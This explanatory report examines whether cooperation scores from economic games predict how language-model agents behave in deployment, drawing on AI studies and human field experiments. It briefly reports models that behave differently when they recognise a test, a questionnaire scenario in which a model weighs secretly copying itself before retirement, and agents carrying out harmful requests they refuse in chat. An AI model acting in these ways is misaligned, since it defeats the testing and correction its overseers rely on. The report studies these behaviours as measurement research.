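# Testing whether cooperation measures predict how AI agents behave in deployment

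## What does it mean for a game to predict how an AI agent behaves?

Companies increasingly let language models act for them. A model may buy supplies, book meetings or settle invoices, and the other party may also be a model. An agent is a language model together with its instructions, tools and surrounding software, acting for someone over several steps. Deployment is its real use, where its actions affect actual users or other parties. Researchers study how agents treat one another by having them play games that economists devised for studying people, in which the choice that is best for one player may not be best for the players together. A cooperation measure is a score computed from the choices made in these games. The games are cheap to run, and some researchers want the scores to be considered when approving or selecting an agent. That makes sense only if the scores predict what the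 agent does in deployment. Psychologists have faced the question of whether tests predict people's behavior for a century, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

### From moves to a score

In the best-known of these games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

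The models played ten rounds against the same opponent and could see the full history, and the score was the share of rounds in which a model cooperated. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in round one and then copying the other player's last move. An agent that always cooperates scores 100% and earns 30 points. One that always defects scores 0% and earns 14. One that cooperates nine times and defects in round ten, when the opponent can no longer retaliate, scores 90% and earns 32. Because the score is an average over rounds, it doesn't show that the defection came in the last one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed a similar pattern across Affonso's cooperation games, cooperating more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth.

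The score also depends on the opponent. A tit-for-tat player scores 100% against an opponent that always cooperates and 10% against one that always defects. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in such games, points out more generally that performance in them can be measured only relative to a population of other agents. A cooperation score is therefore incomplete without a list of the opponents.

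Public goods games extend the problem to a group. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents start with ten tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each token in the pool pays 0.3 tokens to every player, or 3 in total, while a token kept is worth 1 to its owner. If all ten agents contribute everything, each finishes the round with 30. If one keeps all its tokens while the other nine contribute all of theirs, it finishes with 37 and the others with 27. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 10. A natural score is the average share of its tokens that an agent contributes, and researchers can average this score with Prisoner's Dilemma results.

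### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. "Disposition" is another word for propensity. A model might defect because it misreads the payoffs, which is a capability problem, or it might explain the payoffs correctly and defect anyway, which shows a disposition to defect. The recorded moves are identical in both cases, which is one reason to look at capability scores (benchmark results showing how well a model can perform tasks) alongside cooperation scores.

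The two also relate differently to success. More capability on a task generally helps. More of a disposition may help up to a point and then hurt, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula. Up to a scaling factor, the probability of success on a task is

σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the disposition, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside that range, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Remove the upper limit and the formula turns into the standard one for capabilities.

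Cooperation plausibly has an upper limit of this kind. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism because hardly anyone would deploy an agent that cooperates even with those who exploit it. A score of 100% is therefore not ideal. A low score also doesn't show that an agent is competitive. Romero and colleagues treat cooperativeness (preferring joint outcomes) and competitiveness (preferring relative advantage) as separate, since an agent can be high on both, as in team games, or low on both.

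### Whose score is it?

Affonso ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Firms rarely deploy a model without such a prompt, and they usually add tools, memory and software that checks or blocks some of its actions. A researcher can score the bare model, the model with its prompt, or the whole agent, but has no reason to expect the same score from each. Romero and colleagues use system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 on each propensity. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the style of prompting changed the long-run pattern of play in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games.

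Two firms might build agents on the same model, one instructed to get the lowest price out of every supplier and the other to find meeting times that suit everybody. The bare model has a single score, so any forecast from that score is the same for both agents and misses any difference in their behavior. Software can also hide differences between models. If a program releases payment automatically on delivery, the agent pays reliably whatever its model would have chosen.

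*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews psychological testing of language models. It reports that some researchers treat a model as one individual under default settings, while others treat it as a population of characters that different prompts bring out. Either approach can work, provided that the game scores and the outcomes they are meant to predict come from the same unit. To make a claim about a model, a researcher needs outcomes averaged over many agents built on it. If the claim is about one firm's purchasing agent, that agent has to play the games with its prompt and tools in place.

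### Six invented agents

An invented example helps explain the remaining terms. Six AI purchasing agents play the same set of games against the same opponents, then repeat them a week later. Each agent also takes a capability benchmark. Over the next three months, their owners record the share of agreements with suppliers' agents that each purchasing agent keeps.

| Agent | Cooperation score | Cooperation score, repeat | Capability score | Agreements kept |
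|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 50 | 78% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 40 | 70% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 60 | 82% |
| D | 50% | 40% | 55 | 80% |
| E | 60% | 50% | 75 | 92% |
| F | 70% | 75% | 80 | 84% |

The last column is the **criterion**, the real outcome that the measure should predict. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a criterion, which researchers can observe directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Cooperativeness is a construct, and the share of agreements kept is one possible criterion for it, though someone has to argue that it is the right criterion.

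The **validity coefficient** is the correlation between the scores and the criterion. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. For the first cooperation column it is 0.69, but with only six agents, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.96.

**Reliability** is the share of the variation in a score that would recur if the researcher repeated the measurement. The correlation between the two cooperation columns, 0.81, estimates this share. Agent A's score moved from 20% to 35% even though the agent had not changed. Ye and colleagues point out that for language models, such movement can come from a badly built test or from the model's sensitivity to context. Whatever its source, noise in the scores or the criterion usually lowers the validity coefficient, according to FORRT's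 glossary entry *Criterion validity*. Psychologists have formulas that correct for this.

**Incremental validity** is the improvement in prediction from adding a measure to the predictors already available. In the table, the capability score alone accounts for 76% of the variation in agreements kept, and adding the cooperation score raises this to 79%. With so few agents, a column of random numbers would add about 6 points on average, so this gain is no sign that the cooperation score contributes anything, despite its coefficient of 0.69. Conversely, OPM's *Designing an Assessment Strategy*, guidance on hiring from the US federal personnel office, notes that a tool with low validity by itself can still add significantly to a prediction when combined with another.

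Studies also differ in timing. In a **concurrent** study, researchers collect scores and outcomes over the same period. In a **retrospective** study, they compare scores with outcomes that have already occurred, for instance by running the games today and looking up last year's logs. In a **prospective** study, they must fix their predictions before the outcomes occur. The six agents played the games before they made their agreements, but the study is prospective only if someone also wrote down the outcome predicted from each score before the outcomes were logged.

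### What 38 games show about 25 models

Affonso's experiment is a good reason to take the question seriously. It covered 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, produced 826,990 decisions and cost $1,950. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four Prisoner's Dilemmas, three public goods games and three others, including one about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same models scored close together on coordination games and strategic reasoning, so it seems unlikely that the least cooperative models simply misunderstood the games.

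The models with the highest and lowest cooperation rates faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models and itself. Among the 16 models that went through the full programme, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate at 56.8%, still far above GPT-5 Nano's. In rounds just after the opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%, a difference that their different opponents can hardly explain.

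Affonso names the developer as the strongest predictor of cooperation, ahead of model size, reasoning ability and generation, but bases this on descriptive evidence without a formal test. The published cooperation rates average 60% for Anthropic's six models, 35% for Google's six and 30% for OpenAI's eight (the paper's summary table gives somewhat lower figures). By these figures, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. Sorting the 25 models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average, so the effect is plausible but less firmly established than the paper's wording suggests. Knowing the developer also does little to predict how cooperative its next model will be. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

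All of these differences were measured in games. Affonso claims in the abstract that the models' dispositions "determine the cooperative outcomes of every economic interaction these models mediate", although the discussion lists transfer to real economic stakes among the things still to test. Affonso also warns that a firm replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini as its procurement agent would get a model that defects 33 times more often. In the games, defection rose from about 50% of rounds to about 94%, which is less than double, and no model in the study procured anything. Affonso's results fill in the first column of the invented table for 25 models but leave the last column empty. A model that almost never cooperates when the options are "J" and "F" might keep nearly every agreement when given a firm's instructions and a supplier's contract, and a high scorer might break them. A model may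 also recognise the game as a test. Ye and colleagues report that the values models express in forced-choice tests frequently differ from those they show in conversations with people, so a gap between behaviour in games and in deployment would not be surprising.

### Ranking, forecasting and deciding

People who say that a score "predicts behaviour" can mean different things. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was tested, and for cooperation scores that distance varies a lot.

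The weakest useful claim is that the score **ranks agents correctly**, meaning that of two agents, the one with the higher score will usually behave more cooperatively in deployment. The cooperation score correctly orders 12 of the 15 possible pairs of the six agents, all except A and B, C and D, and E and F. That could be good enough for deciding which agents to examine first.

A stronger claim is that the score **forecasts rates of behaviour**. Agent A cooperated in 20% of rounds but kept 78% of its agreements, so a forecaster needs a rule to convert the score into a rate. A straight line fitted to the six agents predicts that an agent with a score of 30% will keep 77% of its agreements, but agent B, which had that score, kept 70%. The validity coefficient doesn't show whether such a rule is accurate. If every agent had kept half as many agreements, the coefficient would still be 0.69,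 but the same line's forecasts would be roughly double the actual rates. A forecaster needs calibration, meaning that predicted rates match the rates later observed, in agents that were not used to fit the line.

The most demanding claim is that the score **supports a decision about a particular agent**. Suppose a buyer needs an agent that keeps at least 85% of its agreements and picks the top scorer, F, which kept 84%. Only E, which came second, met the requirement. The buyer chose wrongly even though the ranking was mostly right, because a coefficient describes the group rather than any one agent. To defend the choice, the buyer would need to know how much individual agents differ from their forecasts, how harmful a broken agreement is compared with turning away a good agent, and whether the capability score, which also ranks F first, would have led to the same choice without any games.

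## Why might behaviour in a game not carry over to deployment?

Cecilia Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is unlikely to help. In the Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that researchers can't draw conclusions about the real world from cooperation in an experiment unless they know what caused it. She names five things that could mislead them: simplified payoffs, sensitivity to wording, famous games in the training data, strategic incompetence, and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Recent experiments suggest that the user's instructions and the mix of counterparts could also mislead them. Researchers can look for signs of all seven, mostly without deployment data.

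### Cooperating for no reason

An agent may cooperate because it hasn't worked out what defecting would earn, or because it falls back on a habit such as splitting every bill equally. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that can expose this. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep what they have left. If it falls short, they lose everything with probability p. Players who split the target equally keep 20 units each, while if nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so the target is worth reaching only if p is above one half. At p = 0, players keep their remaining units whether or not they reach the target, and nobody gets the pool back, so contributing loses the player units and helps no one.

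The table shows how much the models contributed, out of 40 units, when six copies of the same model played together. One prompt described the game neutrally and gave no goal. The other added that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The "some risk" columns average games at 10% and 90% risk.

| Model | No risk, no goal | No risk, selfish goal | Some risk, no goal | Some risk, selfish goal |
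|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 19.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 18.7 | 8.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 39.7 | 37.7 |

Without a stated goal, four of the five models contributed at least 18 units when there was nothing to protect, which neither kindness nor caution can explain. Some of it may not be incompetence either. When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Claude and Gemini models were usually right, and their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar gap between knowledge and action in coordination games.

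In *CoopEval*, the older model GPT-4o seems to have cooperated out of incompetence. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, and in one-shot games the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. In some cases it identified the action that always earned more points, then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". A firm that mistook this for goodwill could find that the cooperation disappears when it upgrades to a better model.

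A model's incompetence can also lower its cooperation score. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, recorded a defection whenever a model's reply was still unreadable after one retry. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that models with hidden reasoning may reach their output limit before they answer, without the researcher noticing.

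### Wording and famous games

Ye, Cao and colleagues' main finding is that a model's cooperation can depend on how its prompt is worded. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both in the character of a strategic, competitive player who looks for exploitable patterns. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the character was described in a short paragraph and in 23.0% when it was described in a bulleted list. The list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, so the emphasis may have changed along with the format. Still, the 75-point gap is wider than the gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Format changed cooperation by up to 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by at most 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a new layout could reverse the ranking of two models.

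Researchers can detect the effect of wording by repeating the games in several wordings and comparing how much the results vary between wordings with how much they vary between models. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers fit a statistical model to an LLM's choices under some descriptions of a task, then measure how well it predicts the LLM's choices under a description left out of the fitting.

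A model has probably read a lot about how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and how they should play it, but nothing comparable about a dispute with a particular supplier over a delivery date, so its behaviour in the game may not carry over to the dispute. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in the training data. Some experimenters disguise the game. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the prompts never named it and the options were blue and yellow, though a model might still recognise the payoffs.

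A better test for recall would compare a well-known game with an unfamiliar one like it. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) made this comparison for factual knowledge of video games. Four models answered 60.5% to 100% of questions correctly about two official Pokémon games, which fans have documented for decades, but only 12% to 29% about two obscure fan-made versions with much the same structure. A test of cooperation could compare the Prisoner's Dilemma with a newly invented dilemma that has the same incentives. If models cooperated at sharply different rates in the two, recall would be a likely cause.

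*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models weren't replaying memorised matches, because they adapted to opponents that could not have been in their training data. This is good evidence, but it doesn't show whether the models' initial leaning towards cooperation came from that data.

### Evaluation awareness

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. It distorts a score only if the model then behaves differently. Tilli cites work from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that models do, and she expects the risk to be greatest in scenarios very unlike the settings where agents now work. A ten-round game for points, with two permitted answers, is very unlike those settings.

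It is hard to guess whether a game will overstate or understate how much a model cooperates in deployment. A model that suspects a test might cooperate to make a good impression, or it might defect because it takes the game for a textbook exercise. Calling the options "blue" and "yellow" does little to hide the test. A researcher could present the same choice once as a game and once within ordinary-looking work with emails and invoices. The wording would also differ between the two versions, so the researcher would still need to identify the runs in which the model suspected a test, for instance from its written reasoning. Researchers could also replay requests from real use, which give a model less reason to suspect a test.

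### Payoffs, instructions and counterparts at work

In most of these games, the players know every payoff. A deployed purchasing agent has to guess what a supplier gains by delivering late, and it can renegotiate, complain or ask its owner instead of defecting. Tilli accepts that simple games make results easier to interpret, and that in complex scenarios it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. One partial check is to change the payoffs and see whether behaviour changes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same number, which leaves the better choice unchanged for a player maximising points. If cooperation changes anyway, a score from a game worth a few points is a poor guide to how an agent will behave over a contract worth thousands.

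A deployed agent acts on someone's instructions, and these can change how much it cooperates. In the table above, the selfish goal cut zero-risk contributions from about 18 units to almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5, but left Grok 4.20 nearly unchanged. At positive risk, it more than halved Qwen3-235B's contribution. The order of the five models hardly changed, however, so in this small sample a score measured without instructions would have ranked the instructed models fairly well but badly overestimated how much some of them contributed. Running the games under the instructions that users actually give would show whether this holds more widely.

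An agent's results can depend on which other agents it plays with, even when its own habits stay the same. In a game run by Huynh and colleagues, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round. In *CoopEval*, repeated play achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation when partners stayed the same, but only 23% to 32% when players got a new partner each round, even though they could see their partners' past moves.

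Games between copies of one model can be especially unrepresentative of deployment. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a road-choice experiment in which groups that mixed people and agents had lower collective costs than groups of agents alone. The mix of counterparts an agent meets may also change over time. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) simulated players who copy whoever earns more, and selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups. Researchers can test how much counterparts matter by keeping the agent fixed and replacing the others one at a time.

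### Measuring components instead

Tilli proposes measuring the properties that produce cooperation or conflict, instead of scoring whole scenarios. Researchers would establish how a property affects outcomes between agents, and separately measure how strongly a given agent has it. Her list has five clusters: basic motives, modelling oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategic behaviour. For a purchasing agent, the relevant properties might include whether it keeps commitments when doing so is against its interests and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers could test one property in many different tasks, including some that are hard to recognise as tests.

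Games are useful because they isolate incentives with little effort. Affonso's set of games, for example, can be reused whenever new models appear. If a deployed agent honours an unprofitable agreement, it may be trustworthy or merely confused, and nobody can set the risk to zero to find out which. Huynh and colleagues could do that in a game, and their results are some of the best evidence for Tilli's worry about incompetence.

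Tilli would probably not object to that use. She accepts simulations as tests of hypotheses, for example to confirm that agents with certain properties produce the predicted outcomes, but objects to making them the basis for evaluating agents. She also concedes that a missing or badly defined property might make earlier component studies obsolete, and that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. Component scores therefore need checking against deployment just as game scores do. A crude game could quite possibly predict behaviour in deployment better than a carefully designed test of trustworthiness.

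### Describing an action and taking it

A related dispute concerns safety tests in which a model reads about a situation and says what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would behave. In their example of a questionnaire, a model is told that its developer will retire it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in the same situation would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a file browser and a cheerful email about an upgrade, and would have to work out from these that it was about to be retired.

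Besides receiving different inputs, a deployed agent composes its own actions using tools instead of choosing from a list, as it would in a game. It also responds to events over many steps, with software that supplies memory and prompts it to plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. They call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

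Studies of self-description give some reason to doubt that behaviour in a game carries over to deployment. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found an average correlation of only 0.09 between what models reported about themselves and how people rated their behaviour. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models correctly named their own most common behaviour on everyday agent tasks 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predict behaviour when both occur in the same session, but in that setting the model can see its earlier answers and may just be staying consistent with them.

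A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is better than a questionnaire in one respect, because the model faces the consequences of its choices in later rounds. But the model still reads a short description that spells out the relevant facts, chooses from a list and uses no tools, so most of the critique of questionnaires also applies to games.

### One agent or a team of nine

Even behaviour measured with tools and realistic work may not carry over if the agent later joins a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders on the same software tasks, with all the agents running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and repeated most combinations about 30 times.

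In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else were treated, so the agents could not meet both goals. In a second task, they built a news recommender and had to balance getting views against avoiding misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent.

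| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most in one task and the least in the other. A single-agent test would not have revealed either result, and the loss on one task did not predict the loss on the other.

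The researchers trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the code, and teams less often tested the whole program or tried to repair harm they had noticed. Differences in these behaviours account statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the recommender gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

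These agents shared a goal, so the experiment shows that the way agents are arranged changes their behaviour, but it doesn't test whether cooperation scores predict that behaviour. *Worse Together* (2026) comes closer to such a test because its agents served different users. Separate agents often did worse than a single coordinator, and the size and direction of the gap again depended on the model and the environment.

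### How much a fixed score can predict

An agent's conduct on one occasion can be written as

outcome = average + agent + situation + agent × situation + chance.

A fixed score can capture only the agent term. If a situation shifts every agent by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but forecasts of rates will be wrong. The agent × situation term is a more serious problem because it covers changes that affect agents differently, as the move to a team did here, and these can reverse the ranking.

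A rough calculation from Srinivasan and colleagues' data covers single agents, ordinary teams and four modified teams. The choice of model accounts for 5.4% of the variance in safety scores between sepsis runs, and the arrangement of agents accounts for another 15.6%. For the recommender, the figures are 23.5% and 6.0%. If a test gives each model one fixed score, the correlation between that score and the outcomes of individual runs cannot exceed the square root of the model's share, which is 0.23 for sepsis and 0.48 for the recommender.

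These ceilings would be higher for a more varied set of models. Five models from one developer may differ less than the models on the market do. Averaging over many runs would also raise the ceilings, because chance differences between runs largely cancel out. A fixed score is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know how a model behaves on average across thousands of deployments than to a firm with one purchasing agent. That firm would do better to test its own agent against counterparts like those it will meet, and to test again when the agent or the counterparts change.

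## How well have cooperation games predicted people's behaviour outside the laboratory?

Since at least 2000, economists have tested whether people who share or cooperate in laboratory games also do so elsewhere. Their studies are the oldest evidence on this kind of measure. The relationship is usually weak, but a few studies have found a strong one, and comparing the studies gives some idea of what a game needs in order to predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

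### How the laboratory changes behaviour

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, explain why behaviour might not carry over. In their model, a person weighs money against conscience:

utility = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here a is the action, v is the amount of money at stake, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely others are watching. W is the benefit from the money and M is the moral cost or reward. An experimenter who watches people divide $10 raises s, so they may share more than they would in private. In one experiment that Levitt and List cite, 46% of people gave another player at least $3 out of $10 under ordinary conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. (Other researchers have collected data that cast doubt on this result.)

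Levitt and List also discuss context, stakes, who takes part, and limits on what players can do and for how long. People defect at very different rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether the experimenter calls it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. When the sum to divide rose from $10 to $100, the median share people gave away fell from 40% to 20%. People gave little when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Volunteers may be more eager to please than people who don't volunteer. Good behaviour in a one-hour session may also wear off. In one field experiment, workers who received a "gift" from their employer worked harder for a few hours and then no harder than anyone else.

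The best example is List's own experiment with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. At a trade show, where they didn't know anyone was studying them, they did so only when buyers could verify a card's quality and might come back.

Most of these findings concern how much people give on average. To test whether a game correctly ranks people by how much they give, researchers need game scores and measures of behaviour outside the laboratory for the same people.

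### Seven games and five requests for help

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, collected such data for an unusually wide range of games and situations. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former University of London students, for three sessions in one week at the London School of Economics (LSE). In the second session, participants played seven games, once each:

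- In two dictator games, one player divided £10 and the other had no say.
- In two ultimatum games, the other player could reject the division, leaving both with nothing.
- In two trust games, one player sent money to another, the experimenters tripled it, and the receiver decided how much to return.
- In a public goods game, four players each decided how much of £10 to put into a fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally.

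At the end of the third session, participants received £30 in notes and coins. On the way out, each met a research assistant who asked them to do one of five things: help carry boxes, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's research fund.

Correlating each of the eight decisions in the games with each of the five outcomes gave forty correlations. According to a summary by LSE, only one was statistically significant, and none remained so after correction for multiple tests. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two significant results in forty at the usual 5% threshold. The working-paper version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), lists every correlation. The significant one, 0.54, was between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gifts to the children's charity. The public goods game, which is the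 closest to the cooperation scores used for AI, had correlations between −0.08 and 0.14.

Each of these results is weak evidence, because each request reached only 44 to 73 people. If the true correlation were 0.14, a sample of 50 would produce a significant result only about one time in six. In addition, 88% of people agreed to the box-carrying request, which left little variation to predict. The three requests for money are more informative when pooled. Among those 180 people, the correlation between public goods contributions and donations was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.13. This is consistent with a weak relationship but not a strong one.

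Participants who gave more in the dictator games also tended to contribute more to public goods (a correlation of 0.36) and to return more money in one of the trust games (0.50). They were therefore not choosing at random, and their choices were fairly consistent within a session, but this consistency didn't carry over to what they did outside the laboratory. Similarly, if an AI model cooperates across many games, the agreement between games isn't evidence that any of them predicts how the model will behave in deployment.

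The 2019 article also reviewed earlier work and found an average correlation of 0.14 between games and behaviour outside the laboratory, with 39.7% of the correlations statistically significant (reported in Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023, *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*). A correlation of 0.14 means that game scores account for about 2% of the variation in outside behaviour. If both followed a bell curve, the higher scorer of two people would be the more generous one outside the laboratory about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

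### Fishers, borrowers and forest users

That average hides large differences between studies. Of the 27 earlier studies listed in the working paper, eight found a relationship, five found none and fourteen had mixed results.

One of the best-known positive results comes from fishers in north-eastern Brazil who earned most of their income from open-access fishing grounds. In *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience* (Fehr and Leibbrandt, 2011), 114 of these fishers played a public goods game. Those who contributed more tended to use nets or shrimp traps with larger openings, which catch less today but let young animals escape and supply everyone's later catches. As an outcome, gear choice has two advantages over a single request for help. It affects every fishing trip, and a researcher can measure the openings with a ruler instead of relying on what the fisher says. A later study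 of fishers (Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt, 2017) has a weaker outcome, because it relied on self-reports. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game said they were more likely to denounce free-riders, but the researchers didn't observe them doing it.

Karlan's 2005 study, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez summarise it, followed 864 women in a village-banking organisation in Peru. Women who returned more money in a trust game were better at repaying their loans, while those who sent more were worse at it, perhaps because sending money is partly a gamble. Contributions to a public goods game did not predict repayment. Averaging all three decisions into one "cooperation score" would have hidden these differences.

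Rustagi and colleagues studied 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. Some groups had more conditional cooperators, meaning people who contribute in a cooperation game if others do. Those groups did more to manage their forest and spent more time monitoring it. The game predicted how groups behaved, but this doesn't show that it would have identified the most diligent individuals.

In all three cases, one of the games closely resembles the problem people faced in their work. But a close resemblance doesn't guarantee that a game will predict behaviour. Voors and colleagues ran a public goods game with 453 villagers in Sierra Leone and found no relationship between behaviour in the game and a survey measure of contributions to a village project fund, even though contributing to such a fund is about as similar to the game as an outcome can be.

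The positive studies may also overstate how well the games predict behaviour, because most studies compared one game with one behaviour and researchers are more likely to write up a positive result. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025), which compiled experts' views on which settings the games should relate to, describes how this can happen. A researcher who finds no correlation can say that the game was never meant for that setting, while one who finds a correlation can easily think of an analogy between the game and the setting afterwards.

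### Turning a game into a street collection

None of these studies varied how closely the game resembled the behaviour it was used to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez did so in three experiments with 440 people, mostly current and former students of their university in Barcelona. A few days after playing, participants returned for an unrelated session, received €15 in small notes and coins, and left through a square where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers scored their interest from 0 to 4 by the links they clicked.

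The researchers started with the standard dictator game, in which a player splits €5 with another participant, and changed one feature at a time. The correlations with donations for Games 2 and 3 are approximate.

| Game | Recipient | Source of the €5 | How people gave | Correlation with street donation | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another participant | Handed out | By computer | 0.21 | 0.16 |
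| 2 | A charity | Handed out | By computer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | A charity | Earned | By computer | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 4 | A charity | Earned | In person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Game 1 accounted for 4% of the variation in street donations and Game 4 for 43%. Nearly all of the improvement came in Game 3, where participants earned their €5 by typing 17 sequences of characters into a computer. Asking people in person, in Game 4, raised the figure further, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

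Earning the money probably mattered because people are more generous with money they have just been given. In Game 2, only 15% gave nothing to the charity, whereas about half gave nothing on the street. People who refused on the street had given an average of €1.96 out of €5 in Game 2, so the game did not separate them well from those who donated. In Game 3, where participants had worked for the money, 47% gave nothing. The €15 they carried on the street was also payment for their time, so Game 3 matched the real choice more closely.

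Different people played different versions, which weakens the comparison. About 100 people played both Game 1 and Game 2, while two other groups of about 100 played Game 3 and Game 4. The jump of 0.40 between Games 2 and 3 is too large to be sampling error. The groups might have differed in some other way, though their very similar street donations make that less likely. No game combined earned money with another participant as the recipient, so using earned money might help only when the recipient is a charity.

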